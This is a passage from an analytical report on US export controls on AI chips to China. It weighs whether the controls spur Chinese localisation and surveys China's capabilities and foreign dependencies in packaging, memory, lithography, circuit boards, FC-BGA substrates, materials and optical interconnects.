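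From 2022 to 2024 the company spent about 10.2 billion yuan on plant and other long-term assets, more than its revenue of 9.4 billion, so it needed capital beyond what its orders brought in. Its backers include the "Big Fund", the state's main investment vehicle for chips. Critics of the controls could reply that a reliable large customer makes such an investment much safer. But state money and the demand created by the controls both contributed, and it is hard to tell how far the company would have got with only one of them.

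Huawei brought its suppliers experience as well as orders. It used to be among the largest customers of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix and bought their most advanced products, so its engineers know what a good supplier does. It has also hired hundreds of former employees of TSMC, Intel and the American toolmakers Applied Materials and KLA. Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei's teams sit in on suppliers' technical meetings and help them solve production problems. With such help, the chipmaker SiEn built two more plants and began test production at 14 nanometres, and the memory chipmaker SwaySure started to explore HBM. BIS added both companies to the Entity List in December 2024.

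SJ Semiconductor says it now mass-produces silicon interposers about three times the size of a single lithographic exposure, in packages of 75 by 75 millimetres or more. That is close to the size of Nvidia's GB200 package. Its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), lists a project of about 80 million yuan to test Chinese grinding and cutting machines and Chinese packaging materials. The company is also using the project to look for ways to replace foreign technology it still depends on. Because SJ Semiconductor is on the Entity List, it has the same reason to turn to Chinese suppliers as Huawei had to come to Jiangyin.

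Growth has since slowed sharply. SJ Semiconductor's revenue from multi-chip packaging rose only 2.6% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. The company reports a tight supply of core materials, which it does not name, and such shortages can limit how much a supplier gains from strong demand. It nevertheless began building two more plants in May and June, at a planned cost of almost 20 billion yuan. JCET, now a competitor, is also expanding, at a cost of $1.1 billion. Li (2026), in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving*, takes this expansion as a sign that packaging is becoming the bottleneck for Chinese AI chips.

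### How far the argument reaches boards and links

Packaging sits close to the processor, and Huawei had lost its supplier. Circuit boards are different, because no rule has cut most Chinese buyers off from foreign boards. These buyers also did not have to put up with bad boards, since mainland China was already the largest producer. Nikkei Asia judged that China had enough capable makers of boards and chip substrates for neither to be a bottleneck, though it was writing about electronics in general, including phones. The last step of the argument hardly applies to boards, because the US had little of this market to lose, and Japanese and Taiwanese companies would bear most of the loss.

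The middle steps do apply, because demand for boards follows demand for processors, and the company that designs an accelerator also decides much of what surrounds it. When a Chinese company buys a Huawei system instead of an Nvidia one, Huawei chooses who supplies its boards and substrates. If those suppliers are Chinese, they gain experience making difficult products for which they might otherwise have had to win orders from Nvidia.

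The effect is stronger for scale-up links. Nvidia's racks use its own switch chips and NVLink protocol, while Huawei's supernodes use Huawei's protocol, UnifiedBus. A buyer who changes accelerators therefore also changes interconnects, and controls on processors can take away Nvidia's switch-chip sales even without a rule on switch chips.

Using domestic accelerators leads less directly to using domestic scale-out networks, because a Chinese data centre can connect those accelerators with American Ethernet switches. For these networks, the argument depends on fear of future restrictions or on government orders. According to the CSIS localisation paper, the industry ministry reportedly told Chinese telecom operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The instruction covers networking chips that most of these operators could still buy legally.

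### The premise that opponents attack first

Defenders of the controls usually start by disputing the claim that a cut-off turned Chinese buyers towards domestic parts. Nikkei Asia reported that US officials believe Beijing wants self-sufficiency with or without export controls. If the officials are right, continued sales would have helped Chinese AI in the meantime, and Nvidia would have lost the market anyway.

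One of the critics' own examples supports this objection. Brookings compares China's refusal of the H200 with its treatment of Visa and Mastercard, which it kept out of domestic payments from the early 2000s while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. Mastercard processed its first domestic payment in China only in 2024. The comparison illustrates Beijing's patience well, but no American export control had prompted the exclusion.

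The critics' best answer is that Beijing had the ambition and the money from 2014, but Chinese companies kept buying foreign chips until the controls made that risky. The timing suggests that the controls helped domestic suppliers, but CSIS concedes that nobody has comprehensive data on the pace of localisation, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of other changes.

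Opponents also doubt that the suppliers have improved enough. Martijn Rasser of the data company Datenna told Nikkei Asia in 2024 that Huawei was "clearly struggling" and could get advanced chips only in small, uneconomic quantities. A contributor to CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* accepts that the lost sales hurt American companies, but thinks the companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more.

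The two sides disagree less about the present than these exchanges suggest. The CSIS localisation paper accepts that the controls have largely kept Chinese factories from making chips more advanced than 7 nanometres and have slowed the deployment of large AI models. Brookings accepts that a shortage of computing power has left Chinese models months behind. The CSIS paper adds that any advantage from the controls may be short-lived, and according to Brookings, Chinese officials seem to regard the American lead in AI models as temporary. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development will be decisive could accept the critics' whole argument and still want the controls.

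## The view that the controls hold where it matters

Defenders of the controls can grant that companies such as SJ Semiconductor have grown and improved. But a Chinese cluster also needs processors and memory, and in the defenders' view the supply of those decides how much AI computing China gets. Put together, their arguments run as follows:

1. A cluster's scarcest part limits its output.
2. In China that part is either the advanced processor die or high-bandwidth memory (HBM).
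3. Making dies and HBM in volume takes machines that Chinese companies cannot yet build, and US rules stop them from simply buying HBM abroad.
4. Better boards, substrates and links therefore add little to China's total computing power.

David Feith (2026) calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint" in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. Feith is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. A chokepoint in this debate is something that few countries make and buyers cannot easily replace.

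### An accelerator needs all its parts at once

Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. The number Huawei can build is therefore the smaller of

dies ÷ 2 and stacks ÷ 8.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study for SemiAnalysis, forecast that Changxin Memory Technologies would make about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 accelerators, while Chinese factories could have produced dies for more than 5 million. On these numbers, another 8 million stacks would allow China to make a million more accelerators, whereas doubling its output of substrates would add none.

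The forecast may have been too low. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) cites reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026. The two figures cover different chip models, so they are not exactly comparable, but memory seems to have held Huawei back less than Patel and colleagues expected.

Counting accelerators also leaves out how well they work together. A cluster's useful output is roughly

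number of accelerators × speed of each × share of the time they are busy,

and better links raise the last term. If the accelerators are busy 40% of the time, perfect links could multiply output by two and a half at most. Any further gain would take more chips or faster ones. For some work the gain from links is much larger, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, where a slow link left the accelerators idle most of the time. The claim that better links add little is therefore too strong as a general rule, although links cannot make up for missing chips indefinitely.

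In *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, lists the networks that link chips as a chokepoint, alongside chips and memory. According to FDD, Huawei's accelerators have weaker links and slower memory than Nvidia's, so Chinese companies need more chips, more power and larger data centres to get the same result. FDD also writes that the rules limit China's access to fast links. This was only partly true by 2025, when the rules mainly denied China the links built into restricted accelerators.

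The chips that link processors can also compete with them for scarce manufacturing capacity. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC was still making the switch chips for Huawei's CloudMatrix384, on orders placed through shell companies. If SMIC had to make these chips, it would have less capacity left for Ascend dies. The same trade-off would apply to any switch chip that needs an advanced process, whether or not they are right about TSMC.

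### The machines behind the dies and the memory

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party traces the shortage to chipmaking equipment. It reports that SMIC cannot yet make advanced processor chips at production volume and that Changxin does not yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The best example for defenders of the controls is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. The committee says this ban is why China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale.

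Feith uses the same example and also answers the argument that the controls build up Chinese industry. China came to lead or compete strongly in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones, none of which faced comparable American controls. Feith concludes, as US officials reportedly do, that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, and that easing the controls would only "subsidize it". These examples show that China can build an industry without being cut off first, but they do not show that a cut-off has no effect on the pace. They also give defenders of the controls some reason to worry, because China caught up in all of those industries.

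### What delay is worth to the Pentagon

Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, focuses on how the shortage affects China's armed forces. He considers the lack of chips the greatest threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Beijing's strategy is to support domestic chips while Chinese companies keep using American ones for their most demanding work. Selling those companies more American chips would help them do that work without making Beijing give up its support for domestic chips.

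Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, which give some idea of the demand. The military asked for software to steer drone swarms, combine data from many sensors and advise commanders. Bresnick thinks it may want such advice partly because Chinese strategists distrust their inexperienced officers. Some documents request American chips directly. DeepSeek's models, which the company trains on American hardware, also appear repeatedly.

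Many of the requests are for small sums. This counts against the scarcest-part argument, because a country that is short of chips for its cloud companies can still reserve a few thousand for its army. The controls probably matter more for the large models that the army adopts, because training these takes big clusters. Bresnick also concedes that several military uses, especially recognising objects in images, do not need advanced chips. He describes the controls as "a delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time to adapt.

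### Foreign parts and older machines

Many who accept this reasoning think the controls have the right aim but too many gaps. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, and that China imported about 13 million HBM stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks directly, including 7 million in December 2024, after the US announced the HBM control but before exporters had to comply.

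Because of these imports, Huawei's early output is weaker evidence of China's manufacturing ability than it seems. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, made this point in a December 2025 letter, where he doubted that China could make the 910C at scale from its own parts. But the imports also show that a control can come too late to prevent the production of several years' worth of accelerators.

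Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, are more worried about older lithography machines. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) they explain how SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips since 2022 without EUV. SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which shine longer-wavelength light through a layer of water. One exposure cannot print fine enough lines, so SMIC exposes the most critical layers two, three or four times. Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of a defect. If 7-nanometre chips count as advanced, the House committee's statement about SMIC is hard to reconcile with this history.

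Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese buyers acquired about 90 suitable machines in 2024 alone. A machine running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour makes 2.4 million exposures a year. They calculate that 90 machines could support several million 7-nanometre wafers a year, even with the repeated exposures each wafer needs. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's actual capacity for such chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, or 540,000 a year. Huawei's own factories add to this, but most of the machines must be making other chips, or some other step is limiting production. Either way, China may already own enough machines, in which case a ban on new sales would do little for several years.

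A ban on servicing could work sooner. According to AEI, DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work on site. But the House committee cites a Financial Times report that Chinese factories have upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers, so they might manage without ASML for some time.

AEI recommends a servicing ban and two changes to the export rules. Regulators would judge a machine by what it can print instead of what the buyer plans to make, and they would refuse licenses by default for all of China instead of only for listed companies. Fedasiuk and Torres acknowledge that these measures would reduce ASML's sales, cause friction with the Netherlands and probably provoke Chinese retaliation.

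Fedasiuk and Torres of AEI regard processor dies as the most important bottleneck, while Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis point to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Patel and colleagues are right, restricting lithography would not reduce the number of accelerators China could make until Chinese memory production caught up. The more urgent gap in the controls would be Changxin's access to Japanese machines for making through-silicon vias, the vertical wires in an HBM stack.

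### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, which addresses both dies and memory. The original version would have blocked sales to China of all DUV immersion machines and of the machines that make through-silicon vias. It exempted existing foreign-owned factories in China and gave allied countries that make such equipment, chiefly Japan and the Netherlands, 150 days to adopt equivalent controls.

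If they did not, Washington would apply American law to their machines. The text allowed this for any foreign product that contained any controlled American content or a chip presumably made with American technology. Practically every advanced chip factory uses such technology, so few modern machines would be exempt. Washington could also restrict the American components that allied machines depend on. AEI's example is the light sources for ASML's machines, which come from Cymer in California.

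The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gave allies 240 days and replaced outright refusal of licences with a presumption of refusal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

On 8 December 2026 a version of the MATCH Act appeared in the House's final text of the annual defence bill. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), considers this version softer than the original, but says it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical machines that China can now buy. The defence bill also includes an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. As of 9 December it was not yet law, but Congress was on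 track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

The Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act in November (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It insists on deciding for itself what Dutch companies may export. Its trade minister planned to lobby against the bill in Washington in the second week of December, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to the same article.

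Giving allies months to comply makes agreement more likely but also gives Chinese factories time to buy. Samsung's December 2024 shipments show how much a supplier can ship in one month. The April substitute would therefore require officials, before extending the deadline, to certify that the extension served national security despite the risk of stockpiling.

### Could Washington restrict boards, substrates or optics?

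Feith, FDD and AEI propose no export controls on circuit boards, package substrates or laminates in these works. That fits their argument, since restricting parts that are not scarce would do little to limit the number of accelerators.

The original MATCH Act might have reached some of these products indirectly. It would have blocked anything under American jurisdiction from going to factories that Huawei controls or that manufacture at its direction. A plant that makes boards to Huawei's designs could arguably have been covered, and might then have lost access to American drilling machines or to foreign laminates with some controlled American content. The April substitute describes the factories to be restricted as producers of advanced chips, which seems to leave out board plants.

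The effect of a control aimed directly at these parts would depend on who makes them. A control on ordinary boards would achieve very little, because mainland China is the largest producer. High-speed laminates come mainly from Japanese and Taiwanese companies, so Washington would have to persuade their governments to restrict them or find a basis in American law for doing so itself.

ABF, the insulating film in large substrates, offers more leverage because, as with EUV lithography machines, nearly all of it comes from one company, in this case Ajinomoto of Japan. Substrate makers use the film up, so they would feel a cut-off much sooner than chipmakers feel a ban on new machines. But ordinary processors also need the film, so the damage would spread well beyond AI. The US would probably need Japan's consent, and Ajinomoto would lose the sales.

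Export controls cannot take back knowledge that Chinese companies already have. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* describes how the American chip designer AMD licensed packaging processes to the Chinese company Tongfu when packaging was still a mature, high-volume business. Advanced packaging now builds on those processes, some of which are at the substrate level.

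In October 2024 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the Commerce Department to consider adding silicon photonics, which handles light on silicon chips, to the Commerce Control List. Their letter also shows why this would be difficult. They name China's InnoLight as the world's leading supplier of optical modules, and cite a Chinese company's claim that it can make photonic chips with equipment and materials already in China. A control might still deny Chinese module makers particular foreign lasers or driver chips, but not the finished transceivers, which they make themselves. Feith is concerned that American data centres depend on Chinese transceivers, and wants the Commerce Department to use its powers over imported technology to protect the data centres.

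## How far boards and substrates have been localised

How far China has localised boards and substrates depends on whether one considers where the factories are, who owns them or where their materials come from. Chinese-owned companies make circuit boards good enough for Nvidia, though boards made in China may use Japanese glass cloth. Factories in China also make large processor substrates, but Taiwanese and Austrian groups own the three biggest producers, and the substrates still depend on Japanese film and laminates.

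### Circuit boards

AI servers use two kinds of board. For a high-layer-count board, the factory presses all the layers into a single thick stack. A high-density interconnect (HDI) board has finer wiring. It starts as a smaller stack, the core, and the factory then adds one layer at a time to each face, much as in a substrate. Engineers call each round a build-up. Six build-ups on a ten-layer core give

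6 + 10 + 6 = 22 layers,

and the board goes through the press at least seven times.

Kinwong, a Shenzhen company, mass-produces this 22-layer design and boards with more than 40 layers. It can also make HDI boards with nine build-ups and 28 layers, and boards with more than 70 layers, but does not yet mass-produce either. AI servers commonly need boards with 20 to 30 layers, or somewhat more.

Kinwong is the world's largest maker of circuit boards for cars rather than an AI specialist. Only about a tenth of its 2025 revenue of 15.3 billion yuan came from telecoms and data centres. It ranked fifth among mainland board makers and eleventh in the world. If it can make such boards, the skill is probably widespread in China.

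Victory Giant of Huizhou and WUS of Kunshan depend more on AI, and mainly on foreign buyers. Victory Giant is one of Nvidia's main suppliers of accelerator boards, while WUS makes boards for Nvidia and for foreign makers of network switches. Shennan Circuits, a state-controlled company in Shenzhen, is closer to Huawei, which has bought its telecoms boards for many years. Huawei does not publish a list of suppliers for its Ascend accelerators, so Shennan's share of that work is uncertain. Kinwong has passed a customer's certification and expects to supply boards for the next AI servers of an unnamed large international company.

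Orders from Nvidia are better evidence of quality than orders from Huawei, because Nvidia can buy boards from Taiwan or Japan and has no political reason to prefer Chinese ones. Chinese companies learned to make the hardest boards partly by supplying Nvidia, whose chips the controls keep out of China. If Nvidia moved its orders elsewhere, much of the capacity used for them could make boards for Chinese accelerators instead.

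Companies with mainland Chinese parents had 32.9% of the world's HDI sales in 2024, against 38.7% for Taiwanese companies. Kinwong, Victory Giant, WUS and Shennan were all among the ten largest HDI makers. Board makers seldom publish yields for their AI products, so it is hard to compare companies' yields. But several Chinese companies make AI boards in volume for demanding customers, which they could hardly do profitably with very poor yields.

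### Who owns the substrate plants

China is weaker in FC-BGA substrates, which sit between the board and a large processor. The three largest mainland producers by revenue in 2025 were Qunce Technology of Suzhou; the Chinese subsidiary of Austria's AT&S; and Leading Interconnect Semiconductor Technology, which has plants in Shenzhen and Qinhuangdao.

Qunce Technology's Hong Kong listing documents name Unimicron of Taiwan and its subsidiaries as controlling shareholders. They hold their stake partly through a Samoan company, and Qunce's ownership chart shows that the Unimicron group owns about 89% of that company. Leading Interconnect belongs to Zhen Ding, a Taiwanese board maker affiliated with Foxconn. Zhen Ding announced in April that it would also seek a listing for its subsidiary (*Zhen Ding Board Approves Subsidiary Leading Technology's Hong Kong Listing Plan*, 2026).

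Qunce's FC-BGA revenue equalled 25.3% of a mainland market of 7.7 billion yuan. The figure was 20.9% for AT&S's subsidiary and 12.5% for Leading Interconnect. These shares overstate how much of China's own demand the three companies meet, because at least Leading Interconnect's figure includes substrates sold abroad. The ranking is more reliable, and none of the top three companies is Chinese-owned.

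Owners decide where to put their best equipment. Digitimes' *News tagged Unimicron* (2026) reported in October that Unimicron was concentrating on AI substrates in Taiwan and had ordered NT$50.9 billion (roughly 11 billion yuan) of equipment. That is more than the 8.8 billion yuan that Leading Interconnect had invested in plant, land rights and other long-term assets by March 2026.

Governments can also put pressure on an owner. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export-control list in June 2025. Still, both Qunce and Leading Interconnect have sold substrates to customers on the US Entity List. Legal advisers to both companies found no breach of American law, in Leading Interconnect's case because the products it sold to those customers did not fall under US export rules. Chinese companies on the Entity List can therefore buy advanced substrates inside China from Taiwanese-owned plants,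 but this leaves them dependent on decisions in Taipei.

Shennan has made some of the clearest progress among Chinese-owned companies. By May 2026 it was mass-producing FC-BGA substrates of up to 22 layers. It is the largest mainland maker of chip substrates overall, but it is not among the top three in FC-BGA. Its 2025 FC-BGA sales must therefore have been below Leading Interconnect's 967 million yuan, and made up less than a quarter of Shennan's substrate business.

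Global Sources' *IC Substrates Rivaling Chips in Complexity* similarly describes Shennan, Shenzhen Fastprint and Kinwong as makers of substrates for memory, mid-range phones and consumer electronics, and says Japan and South Korea dominate the high end. Global Sources is a trade marketplace, not a research body, and its description omits Shennan's 22-layer products, but it probably still fits most of what these companies sell.

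### What one plant can make

Leading Interconnect mass-produces FC-BGA substrates with up to 26 layers, lines 9 microns wide and gaps of 12 microns. Van Eisden and colleagues give the same line width and gap for current substrates worldwide. The company's substrates measure up to 120 by 120 millimetres, compared with 81 by 75 for Nvidia's GB200 package. Its samples have reached lines and gaps of 8 microns. It has also passed certification for substrates that carry 2-nanometre chips. No mainland factory can make such chips, so at least some of the company's most advanced substrates are probably for foreign processors.

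The company's FC-BGA output has grown fast, though by less than its production count suggests. It counts panels (large sheets later cut into individual substrates) at the stage where it adds layers of ABF film. By that count, production rose from 116,000 panels in 2023 to 727,000 in 2025, but the company sold only 123,000 finished panels in 2025.

| Leading Interconnect | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
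|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-BGA panels counted at the film stage | 116,000 | 446,000 | 727,000 | 280,000 |
| FC-BGA panels sold | 12,706 | 68,314 | 123,315 | 47,233 |
| Film-stage count per panel sold | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| FC-BGA revenue (million yuan) | 128 | 538 | 967 | 372 |
| Gross margin of the whole company | −43% | −5% | 3.5% | 16% |

The likely explanation is that the same panel goes through the film stage several times, once for each pair of layers. Six passes on a two-layer core would make a 14-layer substrate. Scrapped panels and panels still in the factory also raise the count. The fall from 9.1 to 5.9 may therefore mean the company now scraps fewer panels, but it could also reflect simpler products or changes in stock. Finished output in 2025 was about a sixth of the headline number.

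The company made net losses of almost 1.5 billion yuan from 2023 to 2025 as it grew, and first made a quarterly net profit in early 2026. It lost money mainly because it put up a very large building in Shenzhen, which it is filling with machines in stages. In 2025, depreciation and similar charges in its production costs alone equalled 23% of revenue. Qunce, an older business, had a gross margin of 31% that year.

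By the first quarter of 2026 Leading Interconnect was using about 93% of its installed FC-BGA capacity. It plans to finish equipping the building by the end of the year and to open a second building of the same size in early 2027. The two buildings together could handle 6.7 million panels a year at the film stage, about nine times the 2025 figure. These dates are plausible if the machines arrive, because a substrate plant in mainland China can reach mass production in two to two and a half years, compared with about five elsewhere.

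Even so, mainland producers are small beside the leaders. World sales of FC-BGA substrates were about $7.8 billion in 2025, of which Leading Interconnect had just under 2% and Qunce about 3.5%. GII Korea's *Global ABF Substrate (FC-BGA) Market Research Report 2024* (2024) puts the share of the five largest companies at about 73% in 2023. Its list of main manufacturers includes Unimicron and Nan Ya of Taiwan and Ibiden and Shinko of Japan, but no Chinese-owned company.

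To catch up, a substrate maker has to match the leaders' line widths and persuade customers that its product will not fail under an expensive processor. It makes samples, the customer tests them, and a small production run follows before full orders. This takes two to four years for the substrates of large processors, and customers who have been through it rarely want to change supplier. When supply was tight, some customers paid Qunce deposits to reserve its FC-BGA lines, and at the end of 2025 Qunce still owed them capacity worth 445 million yuan.

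It is also hard to tell how much of this capacity serves Chinese accelerators. Leading Interconnect's revenue from AI and other high-performance chips rose from 27 million yuan in 2023 to 716 million in 2025. But it sells mainly to packaging companies, which assemble chips for many designers. The largest of these customers is Taiwanese and the second largest is from mainland China. Mainland customers accounted for 57% of its total revenue in 2025, up from 36% in 2023.

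### Film, glass, foil and resin

Four of Leading Interconnect's five largest suppliers in 2025 were Japanese. They sold it ABF film, laminates and the protective ink that covers a substrate's outer wiring, and together accounted for about a quarter of its purchasing spend. The fifth, a Chinese company, sold it gold salts for plating. In 2023 and 2024 the top five also included a subsidiary of an American-listed company, which supplied plating chemicals.

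ABF has the fewest substitutes. According to Fortune (2021), Intel pioneered substrates of this type in the late 1990s, and the film takes its name from Ajinomoto. Substrate makers have tuned their presses, lasers and plating baths to it ever since. A rival film has to insulate well, absorb little of a high-speed signal, expand little with heat, allow clean laser drilling and bond to smooth copper. Leading Interconnect could not make its FC-BGA substrates without ABF, though it spent only 109 million yuan on the film in 2025, or about 11% of its FC-BGA revenue.

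Zhejiang Huazheng New Material sells a Chinese alternative to ABF called CBF, which it developed with a research institute in Shenzhen. In 2025 customers were still testing it and placing small orders. After a substrate maker accepts a new film, the packaging company and the chip designer still have to test the finished substrate. If that takes the usual two to four years, a film that entered trials for large processors in 2025 would reach them in volume between 2027 and 2029. A Chinese buyer who had lost access to ABF would probably accept a shorter test and more failures.

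The glass cloth inside a substrate's core affects how much a large package warps. Silicon expands about 3 parts per million per degree, while ordinary electronic glass expands nearly twice as much. Nittobo of Japan makes most of the world's low-expansion cloth, known as T-glass, which expands about as much as silicon. Two companies in China have begun to sell similar cloth: Taishan Fiberglass, part of the state-owned Sinoma group, and Grace Fabric Technology of Shanghai. They are not yet equal to Nittobo, because the makers of large AI packages are slow to approve a new cloth.

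The newest AI boards need HVLP4, the fourth generation of the smooth copper foil used in fast circuit boards. Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku leads in HVLP foil. In 2025, Tongguan Copper Foil of Anhui was selling the first three generations in volume, while customers were testing its fourth.

China is closer to self-sufficiency in the resins that hold a board together. Shengquan and Sichuan EM Technology make several low-loss types, which Chinese laminate makers use. Shengyi and Nanya New Material sell high-speed laminates, and Huawei has approved Nanya's full high-speed range. A Chinese accelerator board can therefore use a Chinese laminate, though the most demanding grades still come mainly from Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean companies. China is further behind in substrate cores, and the large laminate suppliers that Leading Interconnect identifies are all Japanese or South Korean.

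Shortages in 2026 tested these arrangements. Digitimes (2026) reported a growing shortage of HVLP4 foil in June, and in July a shortage of ABF substrates that it expected to put pressure on buyers until 2028. In September Digitimes (2026) reported that Panasonic had raised its prices for the second time that year for laminates and other board materials. These reports cover the world market, so they do not show that suppliers treated Chinese customers worse than others.

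Shortages and higher material prices still affected Chinese companies. Kinwong's revenue rose by 18% in the first four months of 2026, but its profit fell by a quarter, mainly because raw materials cost more. Leading Interconnect said it had faced no significant shortage. Large customers with long-term contracts usually get scarce material first, and few Chinese-owned substrate makers are large customers yet. The shortages also give Chinese material makers an opportunity, because buyers become willing to test unproven cloth or foil that they would normally ignore.

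### Drills and exposure tools

A Chinese company, Circuit Fabology of Hefei, is already a leading supplier of the exposure machines that board factories use to mark out wiring. Its direct-imaging tools draw the pattern with a laser instead of shining light through a mask. Lee, writing for the business site Bamboo Works, puts the company's share of the world market for board-making tools of this type at 15% in 2024. Its revenue grew by nearly 48% in 2025. Its main foreign rivals include Orbotech of Israel, which belongs to the American toolmaker KLA.

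China has partly localised its drilling equipment. Han's CNC of Shenzhen is a major supplier of mechanical drills for circuit boards and also sells laser drills. But makers of large substrates still favour laser drills from Japan's Mitsubishi Electric and Via Mechanics, whose machines can drill many thousands of holes a minute with position errors of a few microns.

Leading Interconnect gets its core machines from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and mainland China, and also uses German suppliers, but does not give the share of each. Its equipment includes steppers, which print a fine pattern one section at a time, laminators for ABF film, and lasers that drill the smallest holes with extremely short pulses. It has also bought a few products that fall under US export law, including one covered by the control list's entry for cameras, which its supplier needed a US licence to deliver. If BIS put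 a Chinese substrate maker on the Entity List, that maker could lose such instruments and perhaps its American plating chemicals, but it could keep most of its Asian machines.

This dependence matters most for expansion, because a factory can run the machines it already has for years. In October, Digitimes reported that equipment shortages were holding back board and substrate makers worldwide. Companies planning Chinese plants for 2027 are now competing with Unimicron and others for the same tools.

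### Could substrates hold Huawei back?

Nikkei Asia judged in late 2024 that boards and chip substrates were no longer a potential bottleneck for China. This still holds for boards, though costs have risen.

Reports cited by Bresnick put Huawei's planned output of its newest accelerators at 750,000 in 2026. Suppose that each needs one substrate 80 millimetres square. A typical panel is about half a metre square, so it holds six rows of six, or 36. If the factory had to scrap half of them, Huawei would need

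750,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 42,000 panels,

which is about a third of what Leading Interconnect alone sold in 2025. Large substrates take more work than average ones. If each had 20 layers on a two-layer core, a panel would go through the film stage nine times, and the whole order would take about 375,000 passes. That is roughly half of the company's count for the year.

The number of substrates is unlikely to limit Huawei's output, even with poor yields. Patel and colleagues found that high-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. Huawei would still have to compete for substrate capacity with makers of server processors, switch chips and car chips, which also use FC-BGA substrates. World demand for FC-BGA substrates was on course to exceed supply by about 5% in 2026, and the gap may reach 26% by 2030.

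The same figures suggest that the accelerators need little film. Leading Interconnect spent about 150 yuan on ABF for each pass through the film stage. At that rate, a year's supply for all 750,000 accelerators would cost about 56 million yuan, or less than $10 million. This is a rough estimate, since the company may have built up or run down its stock, but even several times as much would be a tiny part of Ajinomoto's sales. An embargo aimed only at Huawei would be hard to enforce, because an intermediary could divert such a small quantity from plants that make ordinary processors. An embargo on all of China would be much harder to evade. Chinese plants could not simply stockpile the film for the long term, because it needs cold storage and does not keep for years.

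Nikkei Asia's judgement therefore holds for substrates as long as Taiwanese-owned plants in China keep selling to Huawei's suppliers and Japanese companies keep selling to those plants. If those sales stopped, China would have to rely on Shennan and a few smaller companies, using a film that customers have barely tested. It could probably still make some large substrates, but with lower yields and after a delay that might last years.

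| Layer | Chinese capability in 2026 | Remaining foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | More than 40 layers, and HDI with six build-ups, in mass production; several Chinese-owned makers; sales to Nvidia | Some high-speed laminates, smooth foil and machines |
| FC-BGA substrates | 26 layers at Taiwanese-owned Leading Interconnect; 22 at Chinese-owned Shennan | Owners of the three largest producers; film, core laminates and machines |
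| High-speed laminates | Shengyi and Nanya New Material; approved by Huawei in Nanya's case | Most demanding grades; laminates for substrate cores |
| Build-up film | Huazheng's CBF, in tests and small orders in 2025 | Almost complete, on Ajinomoto |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Taishan Fiberglass and Grace Fabric, in commercial sale | Nittobo for most large packages |
| Smooth copper foil | Tongguan: three generations in volume; fourth in customer tests in 2025 | Newest grades, mainly from Japan |
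| Low-loss resins | Several types in volume from Shengquan and Sichuan EM | Some grades for the fastest boards |
| Exposure tools | Circuit Fabology, with 15% of the world market for direct imaging of boards | Steppers for the finest substrates |
| Drills | Han's CNC, strong in mechanical drilling | Japanese laser drills for large substrates |

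## How far interconnects have been localised

A builder needs transceivers, switch chips, connectors, cables and a protocol that the linked chips share to join boards into a cluster. China is stronger here than in substrates because Chinese companies make most of the world's optical transceivers. But the transceivers contain American and Japanese chips, and Chinese switch chips carry much less data than Broadcom's fastest.

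### Optical transceivers

Seven of the ten largest transceiver makers are Chinese, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Component Powerhouse Faces Geopolitical Reckoning* (2026). The top two, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, together hold over 60% of the market for modules that carry 800 gigabits a second or more. Makers worldwide shipped almost 20 million modules of 400 gigabits a second or more in the first quarter of 2026, up 145% on a year earlier, and Innolight led by a wide margin (Cignal AI, *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles*, 2026).

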